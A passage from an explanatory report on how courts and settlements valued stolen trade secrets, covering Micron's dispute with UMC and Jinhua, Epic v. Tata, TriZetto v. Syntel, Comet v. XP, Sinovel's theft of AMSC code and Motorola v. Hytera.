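The valuation mattered legally because it set the maximum fine at three times $8.75bn, or $26.25bn. The Justice Department announced a maximum of more than $20bn for each company. President Trump also used the figure, telling the United Nations in 2019 that Micron's designs were "valued at up to $8.7 billion", according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). In Todd's interview *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ’s ‘China Initiative’ Case Against UMC Down* (2020), UMC's lawyer Leslie Caldwell described the government as seeking up to $9bn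 in damages. But the Justice Department's civil suit, *United States’ Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2018), sought orders against exporting the chips and passing on the secrets, not damages.

### What Jinhua agreed to pay

Under the contract, UMC would develop the DRAM process and Jinhua would build the factory and make the chips. Jinhua would provide $300m for development equipment and pay UMC $400m as the work progressed. The companies would own the results jointly. Prosecutors dated the agreement to January 2016, and UMC said it finalised the terms that May. Both dates were well before the Taiwanese search and Micron's December 2017 lawsuit.

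That timing makes the contract unusual evidence, because Jinhua and UMC set the price while making an investment decision rather than guessing what a court would do, and Jinhua would have to pay it.

Jinhua presumably thought the finished process was worth at least the $700m price, and UMC presumably expected to spend less than that developing it. If UMC planned to develop the process honestly, as it maintains, the contract suggests that a competent chipmaker could do the work for at most $700m, which is 8% of the prosecutors' top figure. If Chen's team was counting on Micron's files from the start, UMC expected to spend less than an honest developer would, and the contract is much weaker evidence of what redoing the work would cost. Prosecutors alleged that Ho had saved three of the secrets on his UMC laptop by December 2015, before the agreement. UMC said that its top management did not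 know.

The price also covered much more than secrets. An honest developer would have needed the $300m of equipment too, so the remaining $400m is a better measure of what was paid for the technology. Even that sum included the work of UMC's engineers and what they already knew. Because the payments depended on progress, their expected value at signing was below $400m. If UMC had an even chance of earning all or nothing, for example, it would have been $200m. Uber's price for Otto was uncertain for the same reason. UMC might also have accepted less than its costs in return for joint ownership of the finished process.

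Other features of the deal push the price in opposite directions. Jinhua may have been willing to pay more than a commercial buyer could have justified, because it was spending state money and its stated aim was to create China's first "self-dependent" DRAM production. But the contract price does not cover the newest of the stolen designs. UMC described the two generations it was to develop as similar to technology in mass production since at least 2012, whereas secrets 7 and 8 concerned Micron's most advanced chip.

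Because Micron was not the seller, the price Jinhua and UMC agreed on also leaves out what Micron would have lost by helping to create a state-funded competitor. Micron might have wanted several times as much for a licence, or refused to sell at any price.

### The fines in Taiwan and the United States

After a four-month trial, the Taichung District Court fined UMC NT$100m ($3.36m) in June 2020 and sentenced three employees to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison (Taipei Times, 2020). Prosecutors had also asked for $700m in disgorgement (the surrender of wrongful gains). That is the sum of the contract's two payments, so the prosecutors seem to have treated the whole project, including the equipment, as the proceeds of theft.

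According to UMC, the court refused because it found no evidence that the company had used the secret or provided it to Jinhua. Four months later, UMC admitted in San Francisco that Wang had put figures from the secret into an early draft of its design rules. The Taiwanese court therefore seems to have been too generous to UMC about use. Still, one early draft would be weak evidence that the entire value of a $700m project came from the secret.

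In January 2022, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court cut the fine on appeal to NT$20m ($719,269) and agreed to waive it if UMC broke no law for two years. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the court also acquitted one employee and reduced the other two employees' sentences to a year or less, with probation. By then Micron had settled with UMC and withdrawn its complaint.

The American fine was much larger. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count and agreed to pay $60m, then the second-largest fine in a criminal trade-secret prosecution. It also promised to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the original charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. UMC had strong reasons to avoid a trial. It earned more than a third of its revenue in the United States, and Caldwell called the case "enterprise-threatening".

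The fine was 0.7% of the prosecutors' highest valuation and 15% of their lowest. The plea covered only one secret, apparently the design rules, but prosecutors had applied the same range to each secret, so the comparison is fair on their own terms. Under the same cap, a $60m fine requires a secret worth at least $20m, which is one-twentieth of the prosecutors' $400m minimum. Some of the difference may have been a discount for UMC's cooperation.

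| Sum | Amount | Share of $8.75bn | Share of $400m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment, highest value | $8,750m | 100% | 2,188% |
| Contract, equipment and technology | $700m | 8% | 175% |
| Contract, technology only | $400m | 4.6% | 100% |
| Indictment, lowest value | $400m | 4.6% | 100% |
| US fine | $60m | 0.7% | 15% |
| Taiwanese fine, 2020 | $3.36m | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Taiwanese fine after appeal, 2022 | $0.72m | 0.008% | 0.2% |
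| UMC's payment to Micron, 2021 | undisclosed | – | – |
| Micron–Jinhua settlement, 2023 | undisclosed | – | – |

None of these fines went to Micron, which wanted "full restitution" from UMC. Caldwell told the court there was a "great gulf and disparity" between the two sides' valuations, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Judge Maxine Chesney, who was hearing both the criminal case and Micron's civil suit, left the calculation to the civil suit, but the companies settled, so she never had to make it.

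### Settlements and access to markets

In November 2021 Micron and UMC announced that they would withdraw their complaints against each other worldwide and that UMC would make "a one-time payment of an undisclosed amount" (UMC (2021)). Tom's Hardware's *UMC Settles Technology Theft Legal Battle With Micron* expected the figure to appear eventually in Micron's accounts. UMC later told investors only that neither the settlement nor the Taiwanese fine had a material financial effect on its business. UMC distributed about $1.2bn to its shareholders in 2022, so it could hardly have described a payment in the billions as immaterial. "Material" has no fixed threshold, however, and the description could fit a payment in the tens of millions.

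Even the exact figure would not measure the value of Micron's claim alone, because UMC had claims too. It had sued Micron's Chinese subsidiaries for patent infringement, and in July 2018 a court in Fuzhou ordered two of them to stop making, selling and importing the disputed products. The 2021 payment therefore settled the difference between the two companies' claims. Both companies also said they looked forward to doing business together, and that prospect may have had some value to each of them.

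By that time, US export controls had removed most of the secrets' practical value to Jinhua. In 2018 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which cut it off from American components and technology. Jinhua had little use for instructions for making chips if it couldn't get the machines. UMC suspended the project (Clarke, *UMC found guilty of stealing Micron DRAM secrets*), and Jinhua ended production in early 2019. If Micron had gone to trial, it would have struggled to show many sales lost to Jinhua. A claim for avoided development costs would have been less affected, because the saving comes before the first sale.

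Micron settled with Jinhua in December 2023 and declined to give details, according to the Taipei Times. The announcement didn't show whether either company had paid the other. Micron's position in China had become much worse since it sued. In May 2023 the Chinese government had barred its chips from "critical infrastructure", and Micron estimated that this could affect about half of its sales to customers headquartered in China, or a low-double-digit percentage of its global revenue. Micron then promised to invest another 4.3bn yuan ($606m) in its Chinese packaging plant, about ten times UMC's American fine.

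Protecting its Chinese business could easily have mattered more to Micron than winning the lawsuit. Suppose Micron expected $300m from a trial after costs, and thought that settling with Jinhua would raise its chance of keeping $6bn of Chinese business by five percentage points. That increase would also be worth $300m, so Micron could rationally have dropped the suit without receiving any payment, however valuable its designs were.

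### What the acquittal left unproved

In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Chesney found Jinhua not guilty of economic espionage and conspiracy. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, she concluded that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, which it had allegedly received through UMC. She ruled orally, and the Daily Journal found no discussion of her reasons in the one-page written order, so the order does not show whether she doubted that Jinhua had received the files or that it had known where they came from.

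Jinhua's acquittal did not change what Micron's designs were worth to Micron. But prosecutors had valued the secrets by their worth to UMC and Jinhua, and if Jinhua never received them, it gained nothing from them. The acquittal also ended the last criminal case in which a court might have had to value the secrets to set a company's fine. The $8.75bn figure is still an allegation that no court tested, and it is weak evidence of what the technology was worth.

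The acquittal does less to weaken the contract price as evidence of value. If Jinhua believed it was paying for honest development, the price is closer to what an outsider would pay to enter the DRAM business lawfully. The verdict does not establish that belief, because it shows only that guilt was not proved beyond reasonable doubt. Even so, $400m is the best-supported figure in the dispute, if it is read as the price of developing an older DRAM process. On the facts UMC admitted, Micron's files may have accounted for only a small part of that price.

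## Tata, TriZetto and the cost of writing software yourself

Jinhua's contract set a price for development work in advance. Without such a contract, a court must estimate the thief's avoided development cost, which is what the thief would have spent on a project that never took place. Two disputes over healthcare software show how difficult this measure is to apply. One appeals court upheld a $140m award for the use of an eleven-page spreadsheet. Another struck out a $285m award, partly because the owner's secrets had kept their full value.

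### Epic and the eleven-page spreadsheet

Epic Systems makes software that hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2011 one of its customers, the American healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente, hired the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services to help test Kaiser's version. Tata had a competing product, Med Mantra, which it sold mainly in India, so Epic refused to give Tata full access to UserWeb, its web portal of manuals and other confidential material for customers. According to the appeal opinion reprinted in Epic Systems' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), a new Tata employee still had a login that he had obtained in an earlier job by posing as a Kaiser employee, and he shared it with colleagues. Between 2012 and 2014 Tata's staff downloaded more than 6,000 documents, totalling over 150,000 pages.

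Tata used some of this information in a spreadsheet comparing Med Mantra with Epic's software. The first page showed which of 33 modules each product had. The other ten pages listed Med Mantra's functions and noted whether Epic's software had them. Tata hoped to sell Med Mantra to Kaiser, and wrote in internal documents of "key gaps" to fix first. A Tata manager who had seen the comparison reported it to Epic in 2014, and Epic sued.

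In 2016 a federal jury in Wisconsin awarded Epic $940m: $140m for the benefit Tata got from the spreadsheet, $100m for its use of other confidential information, and $700m in punitive damages, the state-law counterpart of exemplary damages. The trial judge struck out the $100m and cut the punitive damages to $280m, the most that Wisconsin law allowed, which reduced the total to $420m. In August 2020 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, capped the punitive damages at $140m on constitutional grounds, as Crowell & Moring's *Seventh Circuit Upholds 140 Million Compensatory Damages Award and Caps Punitive Damages* (2020) reported. That left Epic with $280m, including the full $140m the jury had awarded for the spreadsheet.

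The appeals court rejected the $100m because Epic could not show that Tata had used anything outside the spreadsheet. Tata had not preserved its download records, and the trial judge had told jurors that they could count this against the company if they found that it had destroyed evidence in bad faith. The appeals court still required some evidence that Tata had used the other files. In the Waymo case, Judge Alsup had similarly barred damages for merely acquiring secrets.

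### How Indian wages set the sum

Epic's damages expert, Thomas Britven, first counted what Epic had spent on all the modules described in the stolen documents. The judge rejected this because the evidence did not show such wide use, so Britven started again with only the modules reflected in the spreadsheet. He then subtracted the cost of code that Tata had not received and allowed for the technology's age.

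Tata's expert, Brent Bersin, told the jury that Epic deserved nothing. But he pointed out that Tata's engineers were in India, where labour cost 30–40% less, so Tata would have spent less than Epic to develop the same software. Taking 30% off Britven's figure gives exactly the sum the jury awarded.

| Step | Sum |
|---|---|
| Epic's own development cost | $306m |
| After removing code not received and allowing for age | about $200m |
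| After a 30% reduction for Indian labour | $140m |
| After a 40% reduction instead | $120m |

The reduction makes sense if the aim is to measure what Tata saved, but the sum then depends on who the thief is. An American company that stole the same files and used them the same way would have owed $60m more. A company that already had a better product than Med Mantra would have had fewer gaps to fill and might have owed less. Bersin also applied the wage difference to the whole $200m, as if Tata's engineers would have needed as many hours as Epic's and the project had no costs besides wages.

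More seriously, the spreadsheet may not have spared Tata this work at all. Tata called it a "stale marketing document". The appeals court answered that Tata had gained a head start because it could use the stolen information to judge whether improving Med Mantra and entering the American market would be profitable, and perhaps also to improve the product. That is a real benefit, but a list of a rival's functions is much less useful than the designs behind them, and an honest company could have commissioned a market study for far less than $140m.

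The $140m award is weak evidence of what Tata gained and no evidence of what Epic lost. The Seventh Circuit only had to decide whether a rational jury could have reached that figure, not whether it was the right value. The uses the court described were mostly attempts, such as trying to sell to Kaiser, and the calculation was not based on Tata's profits.

### Why TriZetto lost its $285m

TriZetto makes Facets, a program that American health insurers use to process claims. Syntel installed and customised Facets as TriZetto's subcontractor, and TriZetto gave Syntel access to trade secrets for that purpose. After one of Syntel's competitors bought TriZetto, Syntel ended the arrangement but kept using the secrets to compete for the same kind of work. A court-ordered examination of Syntel's computers found that the company was collecting the secrets for future projects.

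A jury found that Syntel had avoided $284,855,192 in development costs. It awarded TriZetto that sum, plus twice as much in punitive damages, for a total of about $855m. But TriZetto proved at trial that Syntel had used the secrets on only one contract. *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (Hamilton, 2026), an opinion in a later case, reports that Syntel made less than $1m in unjust profit from that contract and that TriZetto lost an opportunity worth $8.5m. The avoided cost was more than 33 times TriZetto's loss and more than 280 times Syntel's profit.

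In May 2023 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, struck out the award. Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues (2026), in *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*, and Yoo (2025), in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, describe its reasoning, which can be set out in six steps:

1. The federal act lets an owner recover a thief's gain only if the figure for the owner's loss has not already dealt with it.
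2. This part of the act exists to compensate owners, so the award must answer some harm beyond lost profits.
3. TriZetto's lost profits already accounted for the benefit Syntel had obtained.
4. Syntel had not reduced the commercial value of the secrets to TriZetto.
5. A permanent injunction now stopped Syntel from using the secrets, and so from profiting from the development costs it had avoided.
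6. A further $285m would therefore be punishment "under the guise of compensatory damages".

The most disputed step in the Second Circuit's reasoning is its requirement that the owner suffer further harm. The critics have the better argument on the wording of the statute, which allows recovery of "any unjust enrichment" that the calculation of actual loss leaves out. The act does not mention a second injury to the owner. The $8.5m in lost profits did not include the $285m that Syntel had supposedly saved. *Milgrim on Trade Secrets*, a legal treatise that the court had cited, later called part of the ruling "puzzling".

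The court left open the possibility of awarding avoided costs in other cases. It said whether to award them might depend on how far the thief had used the secret to develop a competing product (Syntel had built no rival to Facets), how far the theft had destroyed the secret's value to its owner, and whether a court could stop the thief from profiting in future.

### What TriZetto recovered instead

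The first jury had also set a reasonable royalty of $142,427,596 under New York law. Justia's *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto* (2023) records that the Second Circuit sent this award back to the trial court. The royalty was exactly half of the development cost Syntel avoided, because TriZetto's expert had assumed that the two companies would agree on that share. In 2024 the trial judge rejected the royalty because it had no relation to TriZetto's loss, as Faegre Drinker (2024) reported. A royalty can therefore depend entirely on the development cost, even when it looks like a separate estimate of a secret's value.

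At a new trial on damages, TriZetto argued that the theft had forced it to cut its prices to keep major clients. Syntel had used the secrets to sell itself as a cheaper alternative. On 30 June 2025 a jury awarded TriZetto $70m, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atos Units Owe Cognizant $70 Million in Trade Secret Dispute* (2025), and the trial judge upheld the verdict in March 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade-Secret Verdict* (2026) explains that TriZetto compared its actual prices with what it would have charged if it had raised them with inflation, as it normally did. The judge also accepted evidence that the price cuts for six clients had led to cuts for others.

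This result undermines one step in the Second Circuit's reasoning. The new figure is about eight times the $8.5m lost on a single contract, so that loss was only a small part of TriZetto's injury. But the new figure is still only a quarter of the $285m in avoided costs, which supports the court's suspicion that $285m went far beyond compensation.

### The split among the appeals courts

Federal appeals courts can interpret the same law differently unless the Supreme Court settles the matter. In 2022 the Third Circuit upheld an award of avoided costs to PPG Industries, whose stolen secrets concerned a plastic for aircraft windows. The Chinese company that took the secrets had made no money from them. It had asked PPG's supplier to make "the same molds", and the supplier alerted PPG. The trial court set the avoided cost at $8.8m and tripled it to $26.4m. The Third Circuit reasoned that the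 payment covered past use of the secrets, while an injunction covered future use.

The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, took a middle course in *Computer Sciences v. Tata* in November 2025. Tata had used another company's source code and manuals to redevelop its own financial software, which was not yet on the American market. The award was $168m, including exemplary damages. The court rejected the Second Circuit's requirement of further harm as "divorced from the text" of the federal act. But it also found it unfair to make Tata pay the cost of lawful redevelopment and then bar it from using the redeveloped software. It therefore lifted the ban on using that software but kept the ban on keeping or using the stolen secrets.

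The same issue arose in *Comet v. XP*, a case about radio-frequency equipment for making computer chips. Three engineers left Comet for XP in 2018 with thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs for new products within nine days. XP had not released these products by the trial, so Comet asked only for avoided costs. The jury awarded $20m, plus $20m in punitive damages, and the judge banned XP from using the secrets.

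In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, vacated all of this and ordered a new trial because the jury instruction was faulty. The judge had required XP to prove that competitors could readily work out the secrets by lawful means, whereas federal law required Comet to prove that they could not. The ruling did not settle the dispute over avoided costs, but it exposed a weakness in Comet's figure. XP would have saved nothing by stealing information it could readily obtain anyway, yet Comet's expert had added up the company's internal development spending without separating protected information from what a competitor could have learned by opening a product or reading a patent.

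Judge David Hamilton, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, added a concurrence that no other judge joined. He argued that awarding both avoided costs and an injunction does not compensate an owner twice, because the payment takes back a benefit the thief has already received and the injunction prevents future harm to the owner. If payment alone entitled XP to use the secrets, he wrote, the result would be a forced licence, and competitors might prefer stealing to negotiating.

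In *Versata v. Ford*, the Federal Circuit let an owner seek unjust enrichment even though the owner had charged licence fees in the past. That ruling also conflicts with the Second Circuit's approach. *Questions Surrounding Awards of Monetary Relief for Trade Secret Misappropriation* considers the ruling a straightforward reading of the statutes, and notes that the Second Circuit's rule would turn a remedy based on the thief's gain into another form of compensation.

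| Case | Avoided cost awarded | Another measure | Outcome on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Epic v. Tata* | $140m | none in the calculation | upheld, 2020 |
| *PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao* | $8.8m, before tripling | thief's profit: none | upheld, 2022 |
| *Syntel v. TriZetto* | $285m | owner's lost profit: $8.5m | struck out, 2023 |
| *Comet v. XP* | $20m | thief's expected profit: over $100m | vacated on another ground, 2026 |

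The Supreme Court turned down TriZetto's appeal in October 2023 and Tata's appeal in the Epic case a month later, although the first question in Tata Consultancy Services' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) was about avoided costs. In February 2025 it also turned down an appeal from a Seventh Circuit ruling over Motorola's radio technology. Smolowe and colleagues note that the Seventh Circuit moved closer to the Second Circuit's position in the Motorola case. The Seventh Circuit agreed that avoided costs are available when a theft injures the owner beyond its actual loss, but held that building a competing product with the secret is such an injury.

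### When avoided cost measures value

A technology can be worth far more or far less than it cost to develop. Hamilton gives the example of Coca-Cola, whose inventor perfected in a few months of tinkering a recipe that now supports a huge company. In Comet's case the jury set XP's avoided costs at $20m, but XP's internal documents suggested that it expected well over $100m in profit from the new products. Development cost can also overstate the value. If Epic had spent twice as much on the same modules because of false starts, Britven's method would have doubled Tata's supposed saving, although Tata would have received nothing more.

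Avoided cost is the right measure of a thief's gain when the stolen technology is worth more than it would cost to develop honestly. Let V be the profit a company can make by using the technology, and C the full cost of developing it honestly, including the profit the company would miss while doing the work. If V is larger than C, an honest company develops the technology and makes V − C. A thief makes V, so it gains C by stealing. If V is smaller than C, an honest company doesn't start the project and makes nothing, so a thief gains V by stealing. The gain from the theft is therefore the smaller of V and C.

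Avoided cost is therefore an upper limit on the thief's gain. XP expected to earn much more than $20m, so $20m would be a fair estimate of what the theft was worth to it if it could sell the products. For Syntel, $285m would be a poor estimate, because no sensible company would have spent that much on development to win a contract worth less than $1m in profit. Syntel was collecting the secrets for future use and may have hoped for many more contracts, but TriZetto proved only one.

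Once an injunction bans a thief from using the secret, V shrinks to whatever the thief has already earned from it, which in XP's case was nothing. If XP still wants to sell such products, it must do the development work itself, so the theft has only postponed the expense. On this point the Second Circuit is closer than its critics to the truth about value. The Fifth Circuit's solution is also consistent, because Tata pays for the development and may then use the result.

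This reasoning depends on the injunction working. Yoo points out that Epic's injunction lasted only four years and that PPG's applied only within the United States, so both defendants might have profited later or elsewhere. If a foreign company has already sent copies to its offices abroad, an American court may be unable to stop it from using them. V then remains large, and the case for making the thief pay the avoided cost remains strong.

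Epic's and TriZetto's own spending entered the calculation only as a rough guide to what the thief would have spent, so the result doesn't measure what the secret was worth to its owner. Both companies still had their software after the thefts and could go on selling it.

### Whether the narrow rule makes theft pay

Yoo agrees with the Second Circuit that compensation should not give owners a windfall, but argues that the court's rule may not deter theft. In his view, Syntel stood to save $285m if it wasn't caught, while a company caught doing the same may have to return little more than it took and pay its own lawyers. He adds that a careful thief could exploit the rule by keeping the secret confidential and leaving every copy within reach of American courts. It could even tell the owner about the theft, wait for the three-year deadline for suing to pass, and then start selling.

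Yoo himself calls these schemes theoretical, and the last one looks risky because an owner who knows of the theft can ask for an injunction whether or not large damages are available. TriZetto's retrial also weakens his argument, since it left Syntel liable for $70m in lost profits, and the trial court had already awarded TriZetto more than $14.5m in attorney's fees. The $285m is also a doubtful temptation if Syntel could never have earned that much from the secrets.

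His general point holds better for thieves caught before they have sold anything. Suppose a thief expects to gain G and has a one-in-three chance of being caught. If caught, it must give up the gain and pay a penalty. The theft is worth trying unless the penalty is at least 2 × G. The maximum exemplary damages, twice the compensation, would be just enough if the compensation equalled G. But if the owner has lost no sales, the thief has made none, and avoided costs do not count, the compensation may be close to zero, and exemplary damages would then be too small to deter the theft.

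Yoo would fill this gap by making attorney's fees, punitive damages or reasonable royalties easier to obtain. Each has drawbacks, several of which he acknowledges. In 2022 the median cost of a trade-secret case through trial was between $750,000 and $2.75m, depending on the sum in dispute, so fees would add little to what a defendant pays for a very large theft. Punitive damages stay small when the compensation is small. Courts awarded reasonable royalties in only four trade-secret cases between 2018 and 2022, and TriZetto's own claim to a royalty failed, although that claim was under New York law.

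Hamilton sees a further danger in the Second Circuit's approach. If an injunction cancels the damages, a defendant that has lost at trial can accept the injunction whenever obeying it would cost less than paying. After years of litigation, the secret may be obsolete, and obeying the injunction would then cost almost nothing. A wilful thief would benefit most, because its punitive damages would disappear along with the compensation.

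These are good reasons to make thieves pay more than they gained, but they concern punishment and deterrence and do not make development cost a better measure of value. The disagreement also gives both sides a reason to fight over venue. Yoo notes that an owner that expects to rely on avoided costs should now sue outside the Second Circuit, and that the company it accuses should try to have the case moved there.

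## Sinovel and Hytera: stolen technology sold in products

In the Epic and TriZetto cases, courts had to estimate the value of development work that the thief never did. When a thief sells products containing the stolen technology, a court can count actual sales, profits and lost customers instead. Two Chinese manufacturers sold such products. Sinovel ran wind turbines on software taken from AMSC, its American supplier, and Hytera sold two-way radios containing code taken from Motorola Solutions, its main competitor. The reported totals still include more than the value of the technology. AMSC's losses came largely from losing its biggest customer, and more than half of Motorola's jury award was punitive damages.

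### How Sinovel used AMSC's code

AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, made equipment and software to regulate the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Sinovel was once its biggest customer, according to the law firm Orrick. According to the Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin* (2013), in March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100m for goods and services it had already received and had contracts to buy over $700m more.

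Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the source code for the PM3000, part of the electrical control system in wind turbines, from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel then installed software compiled from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts. The builders of those turbines helped the investigators. In January 2018 a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud.

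### What AMSC's losses consisted of

According to the South China Morning Post, prosecutors alleged in 2013 that the theft had cheated AMSC out of more than $800m, and AMSC claimed at least that much. The figure is the sum of Sinovel's unpaid bills and future orders, so it measures AMSC's trade with Sinovel, not the value of the code.

Sinovel would have owed the $100m even if nobody had stolen anything. The $700m was revenue, and AMSC would have spent part of it making the equipment. If AMSC kept 30 cents of each dollar, for example, the lost profit would be $210m. Sinovel might also have cancelled some orders without the theft. If each order had an even chance of being cancelled, the expected loss due to the theft would be $105m, about an eighth of the prosecutors' figure.

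A larger share is arguable because, as long as Sinovel needed AMSC's software, AMSC could withhold it until Sinovel paid its bills and took its deliveries. The stolen code ended that dependence. A program can protect sales worth far more than it cost to write, but this value depends on AMSC's position as a supplier as well as on the code.

When the judge sentenced Sinovel in July 2018, he found that AMSC had lost more than $550m, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Before the 2026 revision, the highest band in the federal loss table covered losses above $550m. The judge was therefore probably deciding that the loss was large enough for the top band, rather than estimating its size.

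The fine was only $1.5m, which the department described as the statutory maximum. In 2013 it had said that Sinovel could be fined up to twice the loss on each count, or more than $1.6bn. The department did not explain the change in its 2018 announcement. The fine does not show what the code was worth.

AMSC also lost more than $1bn in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, over half of its workforce. The fall in equity exceeded the total revenue from the disputed contracts, so investors must also have been reacting to something else, such as the loss of later orders they had expected or doubts about AMSC's survival. The shares would presumably also have fallen sharply if Sinovel had lawfully switched to another supplier.

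### What the $57.5m settlement covered

Three days before the sentencing, Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5m. It paid $32.5m the next day, and AMSC (2018) announced in December that it had received the remaining $25m. The $59m that the South China Morning Post reported Sinovel must pay "as punishment" was the settlement plus a $1.5m fine.

AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing with the American securities regulator, includes the full agreement. The agreement describes the same $57.5m as "overdue payment" in one clause and as restitution for the crime in another. It also grants Sinovel a licence to some of AMSC's software, with no fee as long as Sinovel pays the $57.5m.

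The payment settled more than the dispute about code. The companies dropped four proceedings in China, including two in which Sinovel had its own claims. AMSC no longer had to repair or service anything it had sold to Sinovel, and Sinovel no longer had to pay for undelivered goods. AMSC also promised to ask prosecutors to consider dropping the charges against two Sinovel employees.

The agreement covered almost everything except the stolen source code. Sinovel could run the PM3000 software in its turbines but received no right to the source code, and AMSC kept the right to bring further claims over the code.

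If the money was "overdue payment", Sinovel paid a little over half of its old bills and nothing for the theft, but if it was "restitution", Sinovel paid for the theft and AMSC wrote off the bills. The agreement gives no basis for dividing the sum between the bills and the theft. AMSC may also have settled for less because it doubted that Sinovel could pay, which would explain why it had Sinovel's former chairman personally guarantee the second instalment.

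| Sum | Amount | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AMSC's shareholder equity | over $1bn | AMSC's dependence on one customer |
| Prosecutors' loss figure, 2013 | over $800m | unpaid bills and future orders |
| Judge's loss finding, 2018 | over $550m | the top band of the sentencing table |
| Settlement, 2018 | $57.5m | all the companies' disputes |
| Fine, 2018 | $1.5m | punishment |

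Only the profit on orders that Sinovel would have kept if it had not had the code bears on what the code was worth to AMSC, and none of the published figures separates that profit from the rest of these sums.

### How Hytera caught up with Motorola

Motorola's case is more informative because Hytera competed directly with Motorola and a court examined Hytera's profits. Both companies make digital mobile radios, two-way radios for public-safety agencies and businesses. Hytera had tried for years to develop a professional model but had no working prototype, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025).

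The Seventh Circuit's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024) describes how Hytera's chief executive approached G.S. Kok, an engineer at Motorola in Malaysia, in June 2007 and later offered him 600,000 Hytera shares. Kok helped recruit two more Motorola engineers, who downloaded over 10,000 technical documents. Hytera copied parts of Motorola's source code directly into its products, including minor errors in the same places. Between 2010 and 2014 it launched a line of radios that worked just like Motorola's.

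Kok's shares were worth about $2.5m when Hytera went public. That figure is a real price for an employee's help, not for the technology.

### From $764.6m to $543.7m

Motorola sued in 2017. In February 2020 a jury deliberated for little more than two hours and awarded the company everything it had asked for, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Motorola Wins $764 Million in Radio Trade Secret Trial* (2020). The jury stated only one total for compensation and one for exemplary damages, but Judge Charles Norgle could work out the parts from the evidence and arguments at trial.

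| Part of the award | Jury, 2020 | Trial judge | After the 2024 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hytera's profits, May 2016 to June 2019 (trade secrets) | $135.8m | $135.8m | $135.8m |
| Avoided development cost | $73.6m | – | – |
| Hytera's profits, 2010 to May 2016 (copyright) | $136.3m | $136.3m | perhaps $14m |
| Exemplary damages | $418.8m | $271.6m | $271.6m |
| Total | $764.6m | $543.7m | perhaps $421m |

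Norgle removed the $73.6m because the jury had counted it twice. Hytera's $135.8m profit already included what it saved by not paying for the development work. Had it spent $73.6m on that work and sold the same radios, its profit would have been $62.2m. An order to hand over the full $135.8m therefore takes back the saving.

This correction reduced the award by three times $73.6m, or about $221m. The jury had set exemplary damages at twice the trade-secret compensation, the most that federal law allows, and Norgle kept that ratio. Any error in the compensation therefore changes the total by three times as much. When an award is at the federal maximum, dividing the trade-secret part by three gives the compensation alone.

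The copyright award was Hytera's profit on the same line of radios in earlier years, not payment for a second asset. Motorola used copyright law to reach the profits Hytera had made before the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect in May 2016. Together the two awards put Hytera's worldwide profit on the radios at $272.1m over about nine and a half years. That is 36% of the jury's total and the only part that gives much indication of the technology's value. The rest was exemplary damages and the cost counted twice.

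Even the profit figure depends on the thief's accounts. The Seventh Circuit found that Hytera had presented fabricated evidence that inflated its research and development costs. Defendants have a motive to overstate costs because every extra dollar reduces the profit they must give up.

### Sales outside the United States

Hytera conceded on appeal that it had stolen the technology and disputed only the amount it owed. Its most valuable argument was that American courts should not award profits from sales in other countries. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument for the trade-secret claims but accepted it for the copyright claims.

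The federal trade-secret law applies to conduct abroad if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States. Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, which the court treated as a use of the secrets. Motorola could therefore claim the profits on all worldwide sales resulting from the theft, including those with no particular connection to the shows.

Copyright law has no such provision. Motorola had to prove that an infringement in the United States had led to the foreign sales, and argued that the engineers had copied code from its server in Illinois. But Motorola kept identical copies of the database on servers elsewhere, including Malaysia, where the engineers worked. Its own expert admitted there was no evidence of a download from Illinois. The court limited the copyright award to American sales and expected it to fall "perhaps by roughly an order of magnitude",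 which would leave about $14m. The trial court had not recalculated the award by July 2026.

If the court had applied the same limit to trade secrets, and the profits had fallen in the same proportion, the whole $543.7m would have dropped to about $54m, even though the theft and the radios were the same. An award limited to one country can therefore be a very poor measure of what a technology is worth to a company that sells worldwide.

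*More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision*, a 2024 post by legal scholars on Transnational Litigation Blog, objected that the ruling fits poorly with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad. It also expressed surprise at how easily the court extended a criminal-law rule to civil suits. The legal objection is serious, but the worldwide figure is a better measure of value because Hytera's gain did not depend on where its customers lived.

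### How much of the profit came from the secrets

Judge Norgle found that none of the radios would work without Motorola's code, and he ordered Hytera to give up all its profits on them. The appeals court held that this reasoning was incomplete, because an essential part of a product need not account for all of its value. It cited a Supreme Court case about a studio that had based a film on a play without permission. The film could not have existed without the play, but its actors and producers had also drawn audiences, so the play's authors received 20% of the profits.

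Hytera claimed that its own contributions included customised products, a colour screen, a model safe to use near explosives and a better dealer network. It also said it sold radios that lacked the stolen technology for about 12% less. The appeals court thought the trial judge should have considered these claims, but did not endorse them.

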